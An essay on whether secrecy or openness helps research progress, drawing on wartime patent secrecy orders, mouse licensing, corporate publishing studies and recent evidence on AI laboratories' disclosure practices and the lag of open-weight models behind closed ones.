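In the summer of 1940, the United States government gained the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. A firm that applied for a patent on a radar component might receive a letter suspending its application indefinitely and forbidding it to disclose the invention. The letter offered no way to appeal, and violators soon faced up to two years in prison. The patent office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War. In November 1945, it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden ending to estimate how secrecy had affected later invention.

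Gross compared inventions kept secret for long periods with those kept secret for short ones. An invention filed in the summer of 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in the spring of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with public ones would have been misleading, because officials chose inventions they thought an enemy could use, which tended to be important. On average, the secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as other patents of the same type and year, so secrecy would have appeared beneficial.

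Gross found no detectable effect in the full sample, but he did find one among firms and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Among their patents filed in 1940, secret ones were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public. Among those filed in 1945, secret ones were about 6 points more likely to be cited, which is what we would expect if officials had picked the better inventions and secrecy had not had time to do harm. The change between the two years is about 13 points.

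An effect that appears only in part of a sample deserves some suspicion, but it made sense to split this one because firms working for the wartime research programme could ask for permission to show a secret invention to people who needed it, such as military suppliers. If this explains why their patents lost no follow-on work, sharing with a small trusted group may preserve much of that work. But the firms also had the government as a customer, and Gross's comparison cannot separate the two effects.

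The missing citations would have come from other organisations' patents. Gross found no such effect on firms' citations of their own earlier patents, so the owners of secret inventions seem to have kept building on them as usual. The loss was also temporary. Patents filed three or four years after a secret one were less likely to cite it if it had stayed secret for long, but the difference faded among patents filed later. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on invention. Citations are an indirect measure, because patent examiners probably added most of them in this period. A citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but the later inventor may never have read the earlier patent.

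These results concern the work that outsiders build on a published finding. Secrecy can stop that work simply by keeping the finding from the people or AI systems that would have used it. The secrecy orders were effective at keeping findings from others. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended.

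If a laboratory hides a training method today, outsiders' agents cannot build on it, just as outside engineers could not build on a secret radar circuit in the 1940s. The agents might rediscover the method sooner, but with research moving faster, a secret kept for six months could prevent as much follow-on work as one kept for several years did then. It is much less clear what the laboratory itself would lose. Gross's data show that outsiders did less while the owners of secrets carried on, but they don't measure how much of the outsiders' work would have been useful to the owners.

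Secrecy also drove firms out of whole areas of technology. Gross's estimates imply that a firm with all of its wartime patent applications in an area under secrecy orders was about 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that area in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none under orders. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was 67 points. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they cut or redirected their research. Large firms find it easier to rely on secrecy, so their patenting should have fallen more if firms were keeping inventions secret, but it fell less.

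We can learn little from this part of the evidence about a laboratory that chooses secrecy for itself. The wartime firms could not patent their inventions, and most could not sell them either. Gross found that almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company DuPont. An AI laboratory, by contrast, can keep a training method secret and still sell access to the model it produced. The wartime firms' retreat would be a better guide to what might happen if a government classified AI research. In that case, small companies without a government contract would be the most likely to give up.

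Gross could not establish whether the United States produced less technology overall as a result, because the areas with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war and had no clean comparison group.

### Cheaper access to research mice

In the late 1990s, biologists could not always use the engineered mice they read about in journals. Among the most useful were Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch genes on in specific types of cell, according to Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues. DuPont held the patent rights, and scientists who had made a Cre-lox mouse and published a paper about it could not share the mouse without a costly licence on difficult terms, according to lecture slides from the Collège de France.

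In July 1998, DuPont reached an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health and the Jackson Laboratory, which supplies research mice. The agreement let scientists at nonprofit institutions get certain mice from the laboratory under a simple licence. A similar agreement covered mice engineered to develop cancer. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues compared research that built on these mice with research on mice the agreements did not affect, before and after access became easier.

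Murray and colleagues found a significant rise in follow-on research, mainly from scientists exploring a wider range of topics, and researchers new to the area began to use the mice. AcaWiki's *Of mice and academics*, a summary of a 2009 draft, reports that most of the additional citations came from people who had not worked with that particular mouse before, and that the new papers appeared in different journals with different keywords. Scientists did not create fewer new mice once they and DuPont had less control over them, though a critic of openness might have expected them to.

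This is direct evidence that openness increases ecosystem breadth. The descriptions were already public, but now people could also obtain the thing described, which papers alone do not allow. A company that publishes a long paper about a model but lets nobody run or alter it is in much the same position as DuPont before 1998. On this evidence, releasing the model's weights would do more than another paper to bring in people with unusual ideas.

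The gain in variety probably depends on human researchers more than the losses in the two wars did. New people brought their own training and questions to research on the mice. Outside groups that relied on similar agents for ideas might bring much less variety to research on an AI model. On the other hand, agents make it easier to start work in an unfamiliar area. A cancer specialist with an idea about how models learn would no longer need to spend a year learning to program the experiments. Access might then be the last big obstacle, and removing it would let in people who could never have entered before. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the thinking the newcomers leave to the agents.

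The evidence from the mice is only a limited guide for companies. Academics probably made many of the new mice, and they had reasons other than licence fees to keep inventing. Murray and colleagues also measured the effect on the field, and DuPont may have gained nothing from the additional research. A company that opens up a model in the same way pays for a wider range of research that mostly helps other people.

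### When competitors use the research

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examines how companies respond to that cost. It links some 800,000 scientific papers, published by American companies between 1980 and 2015, to the patents that cited them. A company whose own patents cite its papers has probably found a use for the research, and a rival whose patents cite them has probably benefited too. An earlier draft, *Back to Basics* (2019), used a sample of 4,090 companies.

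Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. Arora and colleagues noted in a 2020 draft that citations to a company's research had become more common over the period, both from its own inventions and from rivals', but that rivals' citations had grown faster. They suggested this might help explain why large companies had been moving from research to development, the later work of turning knowledge into products. By 2018, American businesses spent only a fifth of their $337 billion research and development budget on research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

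This study measures the losses from openness more than any benefit, and it fits the prediction that laboratories will publish less as agents get better at copying. A company that loses sales because a rival used its paper has the same reason to hold back whether people or agents wrote the paper. Cause is harder to infer here than from a war or a sudden change in licensing, because nobody assigned rivals to companies at random. A busy field might attract many rivals and also give companies other reasons to change how much research they do.

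The result is also difficult to apply to AI because Arora and colleagues measured research by published papers. A company that did as much science as before but stopped publishing it would look the same in their data as one that had closed its laboratory. This may not have mattered much for a manufacturer in 1990, since scientists generally expected to publish their research. But frontier laboratories that restrict publication can respond to rivals by publishing less while doing just as much research.

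Agents would strengthen both of the forces that Arora and colleagues describe. A laboratory that can test a new finding in its own systems within days will get more use from its research, which is a reason to do more of it. Rivals with similar agents will get more use from whatever the laboratory publishes, which is a reason to do research without publishing it. In the past, good scientists did not want to work for companies that didn't publish, but agents might remove that disadvantage.

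### What researchers give up in order to publish

This preference is hard to measure across a whole profession because the best scientists tend to get offers with both high pay and the freedom to publish, so the two may seem to go together. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing the offers each postdoctoral biologist received, using biologists who had several. If one firm offers a biologist $80,000 without the right to publish and another offers the same biologist $60,000 with it, the $20,000 difference cannot be due to ability.

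Stern found that firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less pay on average. The gap appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. It remained when he left out offers from universities, so it was not just due to lower pay in academia.

A firm might let its scientists publish because they enjoy it and will accept less money. Stern also considered that taking part in science might be a "ticket of admission" to outside knowledge, a motive close to the one in absorptive capacity theory. This could raise pay if it made scientists more productive and the firm shared the gain with them. The 25% reduction in pay is net of any such effect, so scientists may value publishing at more than that. But the scientists in the study were biologists near the start of their careers, for whom a good publication record might decide the next job. Senior AI researchers might value publishing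 less, or more.

Of the arguments for openness, the talent argument depends most on human researchers. As agents take over the work, a laboratory spends less on people relative to computing power, so the salary discount it gets from openness is worth less. If salaries make up 40% of the laboratory's budget, a 25% discount on them saves 10% of the budget. If automation reduces salaries to 4% of the budget, the same discount saves 1%, which could easily be less than the harm done by a single paper that helps a competitor.

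But the researchers who remain may be worth more to the laboratory than their salaries. Suppose it now has 20 researchers, each directing agents that use $50 million of computing power a year. A very good researcher who gets 5% more out of those agents than an ordinary one would add $2.5 million of value a year. The laboratory would care much more about losing that person to a competitor than about saving on their salary. A few such people would have more bargaining power than the large research staff they replaced, and they could use it to insist on publishing.

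The researchers could also use their bargaining power to ask for money. Suppose each of the 20 would work for $900,000 a year with the right to publish or $1.2 million without it, which is Stern's 25% discount. The laboratory could pay all of them not to publish for an extra $6 million a year, compared with $1 billion for computing power. It would probably do so and keep its methods secret. The bargaining argument supports openness only if some of the best researchers care about publishing far more than the average biologist in Stern's sample did, or are already so rich that another $300,000 makes no difference. Both seem possible for a small group at the top of a well-paid field.

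Researchers' bargaining power also depends on where else they could work. If one frontier laboratory allows publishing, the others risk losing people to it. If none does, researchers who want to publish have to leave for a university or a start-up, and probably give up most of the computing power that made their work worth publishing. If agents learn to choose research directions as well as the remaining researchers do, those researchers lose their bargaining power altogether.

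Even if a laboratory lets its researchers publish, outsiders may not benefit much. The laboratory could let its best people publish only on subjects that don't help competitors, such as ways to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning, and keep its training methods secret. The researchers would still have a public reputation, but other groups would learn nothing about how to train a better model.

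## What AI laboratories publish and what their researchers expect

For about a decade, technology companies let many of their AI researchers publish freely. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, they lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs, which then filtered back into universities. The companies have since taken back much of that freedom. They started doing so well before agents took over a good part of the research, which suggests that the reason was not that agents had made outsiders less useful.

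### How the laboratories closed

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Skilled groups could build one from the paper, and Google's main competitors were among those that did. Mohamed Abdalla, who studies AI ethics at the University of Alberta, regards the paper as a classic cautionary tale, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, though the company benefited from using transformers in its own products.

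Eastwood writes in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management that universities and companies did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s, but that companies have since gained an advantage in computing power and data. If a few companies had decided to stop publishing in 2023, the field would therefore have lost much more than it would have in 2000.

The race to sell AI products like ChatGPT sped up after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Semafor reports that top AI firms then asked employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI gave the model's test scores but withheld its size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to release generative AI papers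 it considered strategic, and had made approval to publish harder to get. One former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a career killer. That fits the evidence that young scientists accept lower pay for the right to publish, although we can't tell from one complaint how many people left. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) describes a study that found the AI industry was withholding key information.

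AI agents cannot have replaced many outside researchers by 2023, since even in 2024 AI systems could rerun only about a fifth of the papers in the CORE-Bench test. But laboratories may have published less partly because they expected automation. A company that thought AI would soon speed up its own research had a reason to hide its methods early, because whoever was ahead when that happened might stay ahead. OpenAI did not give this reason in 2023, though the "competition" it cited could include it.

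### What a count of papers captures

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed. They looked for papers from all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. A unicorn is a private company that investors value at more than $1 billion. They counted a paper only if someone at the company had led the work. 许 gives the rule as first or corresponding author, while Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, gives it as first or last author. The search found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed papers and 688 were preprints.

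Of 317 AI unicorns, 166 had published no research papers, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The top 16 companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI had 39.4% of the citations, followed by the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6%. Even at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more of these papers. A company's valuation had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017).

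Ioannidis had earlier criticised Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that made grand claims without publishing research and turned out to be a fraud. The comparison is weaker for claims that customers can test. A programmer who pays for an AI model can see whether its code runs, whereas a patient could not tell whether a Theranos test was accurate. Papers still matter for claims that customers cannot check, such as how safe a model is or how a company trained it so cheaply.

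The preprint is weaker evidence about frontier laboratories than its headline figure suggests. It covers private companies, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft. The unicorns led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, or about one in a thousand, but that figure is not the whole industry's share. Most of the 317 companies are not frontier laboratories either. A start-up that sells software built on someone else's model may have no research to publish.

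The totals also do not show the field becoming less open. If the 950 papers from 2025 were counted by the same rule as the 2,077 from the whole period, 46% of the papers led by unicorns appeared in that year. More companies had become unicorns by then, so each one may not have been publishing more, but the figure gives little sign that unicorns as a group were publishing less. The citation shares mostly reflect the past, because papers collect citations over many years.

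Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected that start-ups work faster than academic journals, which can take months or years to review a paper. Many AI companies therefore announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data. The preprint did not track these posts and reports. Ghosh thinks it matters little whether a result appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work and build on it.

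Hammersley (2026) recounts in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge tweeted during the football World Cup final in July 2026 that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. It was one of the best-known results of the year, and he announced it without a blog post. His tweets linked to an online calculator where anyone could enter two different sets of numbers and see that the equations gave the same answer for both, which meant the equations could not be reversed. Mathematicians confirmed the result within about a day.

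A count of papers would have missed that announcement, even though it gave outsiders everything they needed to check it. But few claims in AI research are so easy to check. If a laboratory tweeted that a new training method had halved its costs, outsiders would need the method, the data and perhaps millions of dollars of computing power to check the claim. Counts can also make a company look more open than it is. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 has the form of a scientific paper but leaves out most of what another group would need to build the model.

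Commercial incentives explain much of this, even without automation. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent protects the drug. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, has said that AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Patents did not make Google's competitors pay for the transformer, and they would protect a training method even less, because a competitor could secretly use it in its own data centre.

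### Where the largest gains came from

How much the field loses when companies stop publishing depends on what they would have published. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which discoveries had made training language models more efficient. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms alone made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

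Gundlach and colleagues measured each improvement by how much computing power it saves. If the old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain performance and the new one needs 10, the gain is tenfold. Earlier studies usually treated this gain as fixed. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the size of the training run and found that this variation accounted for most of the progress.

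Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, retraining it after each removal. Most of the components had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, multiplied to a predicted total of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for what they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100 for small models, far short of 22,000.

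Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger change was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, 29 times at a more demanding level, and about 77 times at the amount of computing power typical of 2017.

The other change was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of the extra computing power into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the data should grow at the same rate, a rule that became known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results for models of the size Kaplan's group tested but diverge for larger ones. Later researchers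 traced the mistake partly to those small test models and partly to parameters the group hadn't counted.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, better algorithms had made training 3,360 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM. The move to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the better budget rule for a factor of 3.7. Together they give a factor of about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. Because gains multiply, they are usually compared on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total.

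Companies made both of these advances and published them. OpenAI's mistake also shows what a laboratory gains from criticism. Its competitor DeepMind could correct the rule about two years later because the rule was public and DeepMind had enough computing power to test it on larger models. If OpenAI had kept the rule to itself, it might have gone on training badly proportioned models until its own staff noticed the mistake. Under the policy reported in 2025, DeepMind might well have kept its correction secret for at least six months.

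These findings are mostly bad news for outsiders with little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more computing power more than smaller ones. A university group that trains small models gets only a fraction of the benefit from a published method like the transformer. It may also overlook methods that help only at larger scales. Suppose one new method is three times as efficient at every scale, while another saves nothing in a small run but its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. In a run a thousand times as large, the second method is eight times as efficient. A group limited to small runs would publish the first method and discard the second, even though a frontier laboratory would prefer the second.

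Researchers outside the AI laboratories could test new ideas on small models and pass the promising ones to somebody with more computing power. Gundlach's group, most of them at MIT, found the difference between LSTMs and transformers using models with no more than 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained models of several sizes and compared how quickly each design improved. Testing new ideas this way would be harder, because the group already knew that the transformer was the better design, and a researcher with a hundred untested ideas would have to do a series of runs for each. Agents could do that work if the researcher could pay for the computation.

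The small models are also the study's main weakness, since the figures for 2023 are extrapolations far beyond anything the group trained. It is unclear how many companies followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues excluded better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces from the total because the available estimates were too uncertain. The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't show where the later methods for training models to reason came from.

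If a few large discoveries account for most progress, it matters greatly whether companies publish the next one. A laboratory could publish hundreds of papers on small improvements and withhold the one method worth more than all of them. The wartime evidence is consistent with this, since much of the damage came from losing access to the top 1% of papers.

### What researchers expect companies to withhold

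Companies that stopped publishing their methods mostly kept selling access to their models. Automation gives them a new reason to withhold the models too. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected them to release the models, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

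| Reason | Expected effect | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Keep internal | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Keep internal | 10 |
| Security and fear of copying | Keep internal | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Value of customers' specialised knowledge | Release | 4 |
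| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

Limited computing power is the reason for secrecy that depends most directly on automation. A company has a limited number of chips, and its own agents cannot use the ones that are serving customers. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would be foolish to rent it to the public for much less than $1 million. Before agents could do research, chips that sat idle between training runs had no such use, so selling access was an easy choice.

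The best counterargument is that companies need money. A start-up founder pointed out that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, so holding back a model is expensive. A researcher at a frontier company added that his employer knows very little about most fields other than AI, and could gain more by trading with people who know those fields than by automating everything itself. This supports the view that outsiders complement AI companies, although it applies more to customers who use AI in other fields than to outside AI researchers.

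One doctoral student expected AI companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. The companies would earn revenue from the cheaper models, and competitors could not copy the original by training on its answers. Outside researchers would have agents, but these would always be worse than the companies' own.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of both. If they are right, a laboratory that has automated its experiments might still want outside ideas, but only ones that somebody has already shown to work, because its own agents could produce untested ones.

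The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Only seven of those 25 worked at frontier companies at the time. Some participants were found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts, so the group had probably thought about these questions more than most researchers. One person devised the categories, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into them for the published charts.

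Where the participants worked also affected what they believed. All those at frontier companies said they regularly discussed AI improving itself with colleagues, and leaders encouraged it. Some academics said raising the subject at a university could make a person look like a crackpot. Laboratory staff see unreleased systems, which gives their expectations some weight. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory, and sceptics noted that companies benefit when investors believe in it too. The scepticism in universities may be the more serious problem for openness, because academics who do not expect research to become closed to outsiders have little reason to ask for access before it does.

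### What OpenAI chose to disclose

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement that the company had used internally for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well each of OpenAI's main models since GPT-3.5 predicts text that it did not see in training. The measure, log-perplexity, takes the probability a model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct word or piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

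Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to agree on a score that none will go beyond until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

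The disclosure gives competitors little that they can copy, because it reports how much OpenAI's models have improved but not how OpenAI improved them. Knowing that a score of 0.76 is possible might encourage a competitor to keep trying, and a laboratory that has already reached 0.75 might decide that it can relax, but a training method would be much more useful to either of them.

Outsiders can do little to check it, either, because models are scored on OpenAI's internal code, which hardly anyone else has. Microsoft did have access to this test data and, with OpenAI's permission, used it to report a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Other companies split text into different pieces and train on different data, so their scores would not be directly comparable. The measure also misses most of what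 models gain after pretraining. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 could reason much better.

Staff at METR welcomed the release, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic had not done so, and had also redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research. One possible reason is American securities law. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi suggests that this made it risky to publish a new measure of progress before the quiet period ended on 14 December. A laboratory can therefore withhold information on its lawyers' advice even if its researchers want to share it.

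Automation seems to have made OpenAI more open in this case. Pachocki thought that AI might produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which was part of his argument for a shared measure. He also reported that OpenAI's progress had sped up steeply in 2026. He attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though he said AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. A laboratory that follows this path would tell the public more about its rate of progress without revealing more about how it trains its models.

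### Competition, security and automation

Once agents do a large share of the research, it becomes much harder to tell why a laboratory publishes so little. Three reasons to publish less have grown stronger over the same few years: a competitor's agents can copy a method faster, a stolen or misused method can do more harm, and the laboratory's own agents can do some of the work it once got from outsiders. A falling number of papers would look the same whichever reason was responsible.

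The kinds of research a laboratory withholds might reveal more about its reasons. Competition gives it a reason to hide methods that rivals could soon use, but not old methods or research on detecting a model's mistakes. Security gives it a reason to hide anything that would help an attacker, even if it has no commercial value. If agents had made outsiders less useful, the laboratory would lose interest in publishing even harmless results, because it would no longer need anyone to improve or criticise them. Researchers could look for this pattern by sorting each laboratory's papers by subject and comparing years in which its agents did different amounts of the work. The preprint on unicorns does not allow this comparison, because its headline totals combine 28 years and hundreds of very different companies.

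Automation could also increase the number of papers even as openness falls. Agents can write papers cheaply, and a laboratory has little to lose by releasing results in fields where it has no competitors, as OpenAI has done with a large set of mathematics manuscripts. A company could publish many such papers without disclosing how it trained the model that wrote them.

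## Comparisons between open and closed AI developers

Comparing developers who release their models with those who don't might help show whether a laboratory loses anything by keeping its methods secret, which a falling number of papers does not show. Open developers have stayed several months behind closed ones, though the size of the lag depends heavily on the test. If the open research community gave its members large benefits, we might expect open developers to have kept up or moved ahead.

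### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used the index to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

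Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day in the period. It takes the best open-weight model released by that day and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question, and the published figure is the average over all the days.

The word "significantly" greatly affects the estimated lag. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

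For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the strict test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are close enough that the two models may be equally good. If the lenient test treated Kimi K2.6 as level with every model released before Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, the lag would be about two and a half months.

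The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Overall, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

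AISI warns that these results do not show how models compare on other capabilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag, for example, depended on the tests used. It was about two months behind the leading models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of them were not public. The model did almost as well as the leaders on public mathematics problems, but it scored 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do, so its own estimate of the gap may be too low.

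### Why the lag is poor evidence about openness

A company can release a model's weights without releasing the methods behind it, and it can release a weaker model than its best. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scores 150. Because both models came from OpenAI, the difference of about 9 points mostly reflects what the company was willing to release openly.

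Closing a model does not necessarily make it better. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without publishing its weights, but the model scored 144.9, slightly below an open-weight Qwen model from July. Although the margin of error is wide and this is only one pair of models, the result suggests that something other than openness was holding Alibaba back. Limited computing power is a likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored within 2 points of it.

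Moonshot may have caught up so cheaply by using published methods, but followers can also learn through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a rival's closed model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several of the laboratories deny it. To the extent that they did, the lag is short because American companies sell access to their models, and it would stay short even if nobody published another paper.

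Distillation might also explain why the lag varies between subjects. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about mathematics. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it set a record for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. The article's headline names distillation as a possible cause.

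The lag also leaves out unreleased models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could win a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and planned to keep it internal for months. Suppose a closed laboratory holds each new model back for five months, an open developer holds its own back for one, and the lag between their public releases is four months. The closed laboratory's true lead is then 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months.

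Delaney and Acharya expect companies to hold back more as models get better at research, as do half of the AI researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer. For automated research, the most important lead is that of a laboratory's internal agents over the agents outsiders can use. Public benchmarks cannot measure this lead.

### Whether automation is widening the gap

If agents were replacing what laboratories used to get from the open research community, the laboratories with the most agents should pull away from everyone who still depended on that community. The lag would then widen as agents did more of the research. Several newer estimates make it possible to look for this pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with older closed ones, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built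 IKEA furniture. The most recent estimates are from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Period or model | Test | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months | Epoch AI |
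| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subject areas | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Several subject areas | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Overall comparison | 93 days | Raschka |
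| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Overall comparison | 177 days | Raschka |

These figures do not show a steadily widening lag. Epoch AI's average rose by a month, while AISI's cyber estimate and CAISI's overall estimate both fell. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same as Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025, even though Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026. But the tests differ too much to be combined into a single trend, and none of them includes internal models, where a growing lead would probably appear first.

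Even if the gap between open and closed developers clearly widened, that would not prove that automation was the cause. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models, then three to six months behind American ones, might fall as much as nine months behind. It said this was because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation. Both changes would slow Chinese developers even if no laboratory used agents.

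The gap in ability could also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the leading models gain 1 point a month, a follower four months behind trails by 4 points. If automation doubles the leaders' pace and the follower stays four months behind, it trails by 8. The gap in points therefore matters as well as the lag in months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap grew only from about 7 points to 8, and the newer figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 11.

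A better test would compare open and closed developers with similar amounts of computing power and check whether the closed ones pulled ahead after handing more research to agents. This would require every developer to report how much of its research is done by agents, and most do not.

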